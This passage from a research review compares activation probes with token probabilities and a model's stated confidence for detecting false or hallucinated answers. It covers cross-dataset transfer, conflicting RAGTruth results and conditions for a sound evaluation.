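A developer can rarely label examples of everything users will ask, so it matters whether a probe works outside its training data. Wang trained probes on one of the two sets of financial questions and tested them on the other. Both sets involve tables from company reports, but the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes usually did worse than token probabilities or P(True), which need no training.

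Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions, and tested it on science, common sense and fact-checking. They then trained on several datasets at once, always leaving out the one they tested. All the answers were prewritten. The AUROCs in the last two columns are averages over the three new datasets:

| Model | TruthfulQA, same dataset | New datasets, trained on TruthfulQA only | New datasets, trained on several |
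|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on new ones. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. It hardly helped the GPT-2 models, but these are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters.

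Cho and colleagues conclude that each dataset has a usable direction in the activations, but that the directions differ. The most extreme case is HaluEval, where a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so it tended to rate false answers as more likely to be true. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Training on several datasets favours a direction they share and penalises cues that work in only one.

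Even the best probe result in the table is no better than asking the model. P(True), which needs no labels, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for Qwen2-7B on the same three datasets, while the jointly trained probe averaged 0.91. The probe's large advantage on TruthfulQA came from training on that dataset.

Other probes have transferred better. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on trivia, and it stayed well calibrated on three new sets of factual questions. Obeso and colleagues' entity probe worked on medical answers without medical training data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their document probes on HaluEval, where they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The scores were lowest on summaries even though the training data included summaries, so a shared task name is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

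*CHORD* applied three kinds of trained detector to models other than the one they had been trained on, and the AUROC fell close to 0.5. This is expected, because the same position in two models' activation vectors needn't mean the same thing. Obeso and colleagues instead kept each probe with its own model and had that model read text from other models, which worked well. The scores of a probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model also differed by no more than 0.02 between training on that model's text and training on Llama's.

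### The conflict over RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the passages that the documents don't support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method they tried scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and conclude that it remains unsolved for detectors based on activations. Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.88 to 0.89 on the same collection. Three other studies also used it:

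| Study | What the probe read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | The original responses, read by four other models | 0.88–0.89 |
| *SIRIN* | Responses, with each task scored separately | 0.83–0.88 |
| *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) | The original responses, read by seven other models | 0.81–0.84 |
| *OpenHalDet* | New responses from four models, labelled by GPT-4o-mini | 0.70–0.78 |
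| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 500 responses, with Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46–0.47 |

The last two rows include versions of the same classifier, the one that Azaria and Mitchell introduced.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 500 in all, about 400 for training and 100 for testing. With so few test responses, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, which is too small to explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.47.

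A probe's score also depends on its design. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole response, read a middle layer and reduced each vector to 512 numbers to prevent overfitting. Without that reduction or a carefully chosen penalty on the weights, the AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.85. In a smaller test with 5,000 responses, reading only the second-to-last token gave an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.70. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes had more than 49,000 inputs but only 400 training responses, and another read a single token. These choices would lower the scores, perhaps by a lot, but none of Rathmayr and colleagues' variants that read the response came close to 0.5.

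Pooling the six models' responses inflates the higher figure slightly, but Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe still averaged 0.86 without it.

Using response length alone, Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.66 on the full collection and 0.71 on its questions, although length was useless for summaries and descriptions. A working probe should usually detect such a simple cue. The probes that scored below 0.5 evidently didn't, unless the cue happened to be absent from the 500 responses.

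Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper also contains inconsistencies. Two methods in its main results score outside the stated range, at 0.78 and 0.39. The probe based on changes between layers scores 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40 on the medical questions in different parts of the paper. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while Aiersilan's similar probe scored 0.998. The two studies presented the answers differently, but such a large gap suggests a problem with how one of them ran the test.

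One possible cause is a mismatch between responses and labels. The human labels apply to text that the original six models wrote, and Llama-3.3-70B wasn't one of them. If the study had paired new responses from Llama with the old labels, every detector would have scored about 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the model as responding freely, but they don't make clear which responses the activations came from. Their good results on HaluBench make it less likely that such a mismatch affected the whole study.

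Small training sets and weaker probe designs explain only part of the gap. Four other studies found a clear signal with different models and methods, so the near-chance scores probably reflect this particular test rather than a limit on what probes can detect in RAGTruth. *OpenHalDet* reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for stated confidence on this task, which is 0.09 to 0.17 below the Azaria and Mitchell classifier.

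### Minimum conditions for an informative test

A comparison between a probe and stated confidence should meet these conditions:

1. The model writes the answers itself, and the researchers fix the definition of a confident answer before they see any results.
2. Stated confidence gets the same labelled data as the probe, for choosing the prompt and correcting the scores.
3. All answers about one question or document stay on the same side of the split, and the researchers choose the layer and token without using the test answers.
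4. The researchers run the probe on a random network and on shuffled labels, and train a good text classifier on the same labels. They report all three on the confident answers as well as on the full set.
5. The baseline includes answer length and measures of question difficulty. Where the model gives both right and wrong answers to a question, the researchers also compare answers within it.
6. People check a sample of the labels, and the result holds under a second grading method.
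7. At least one test set comes from a domain that the probe didn't train on.
8. The researchers report what the probe adds to stated confidence, with an interval, and have enough confident errors to make that interval narrow.

A study can be useful without meeting all eight conditions. For example, a company that wants to monitor one fixed task can skip testing the probe on a new domain, but then it shouldn't claim that the probe detects false answers in general.

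### What each result would mean

If the probe detects errors better than stated confidence does, adds information to it and keeps its advantage in a new domain, a developer has good reason to use the probe, preferably together with stated confidence. These results still wouldn't show that the model knows the right answer. The probe may only have learned to give doubtful answers moderate scores, as Liu and colleagues found with older models. Obeso and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues also detected errors by running one model on another's text, so a detector can succeed without access to the writing model's knowledge. A claim about hidden knowledge needs further evidence, such as the model giving the right answer under a different prompt.

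A probe that outperforms the model's stated confidence only in its training domain can still save work for a company whose questions change little. If the questions change, the company would have to label new answers and retrain the probe. Such a result is weak evidence for a general representation of truth, since the probe may have learned which calculations or topics the model tends to get wrong. But it doesn't rule one out, because Cho and colleagues' probes failed on new datasets until joint training revealed a direction that several datasets shared.

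When a probe and the model's stated confidence have the same AUROC, asking the model is usually the better choice because it requires no access to activations. The two signals can still catch different errors, so the combination is worth testing before discarding the probe. A tie also doesn't show that the activations contain only the information reflected in the stated confidence. Orgad and colleagues raised one probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 just by reading a different token.

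If the probe loses, a developer shouldn't deploy it, but it may have lost because of how the researchers built it. A model computes its token probabilities from the activations in its last layer, so a probe on those activations that loses to token probability has failed to extract information that must be there. A loss to stated confidence is harder to interpret, because the model also uses activations it computes after the answer, while processing the request for a rating.
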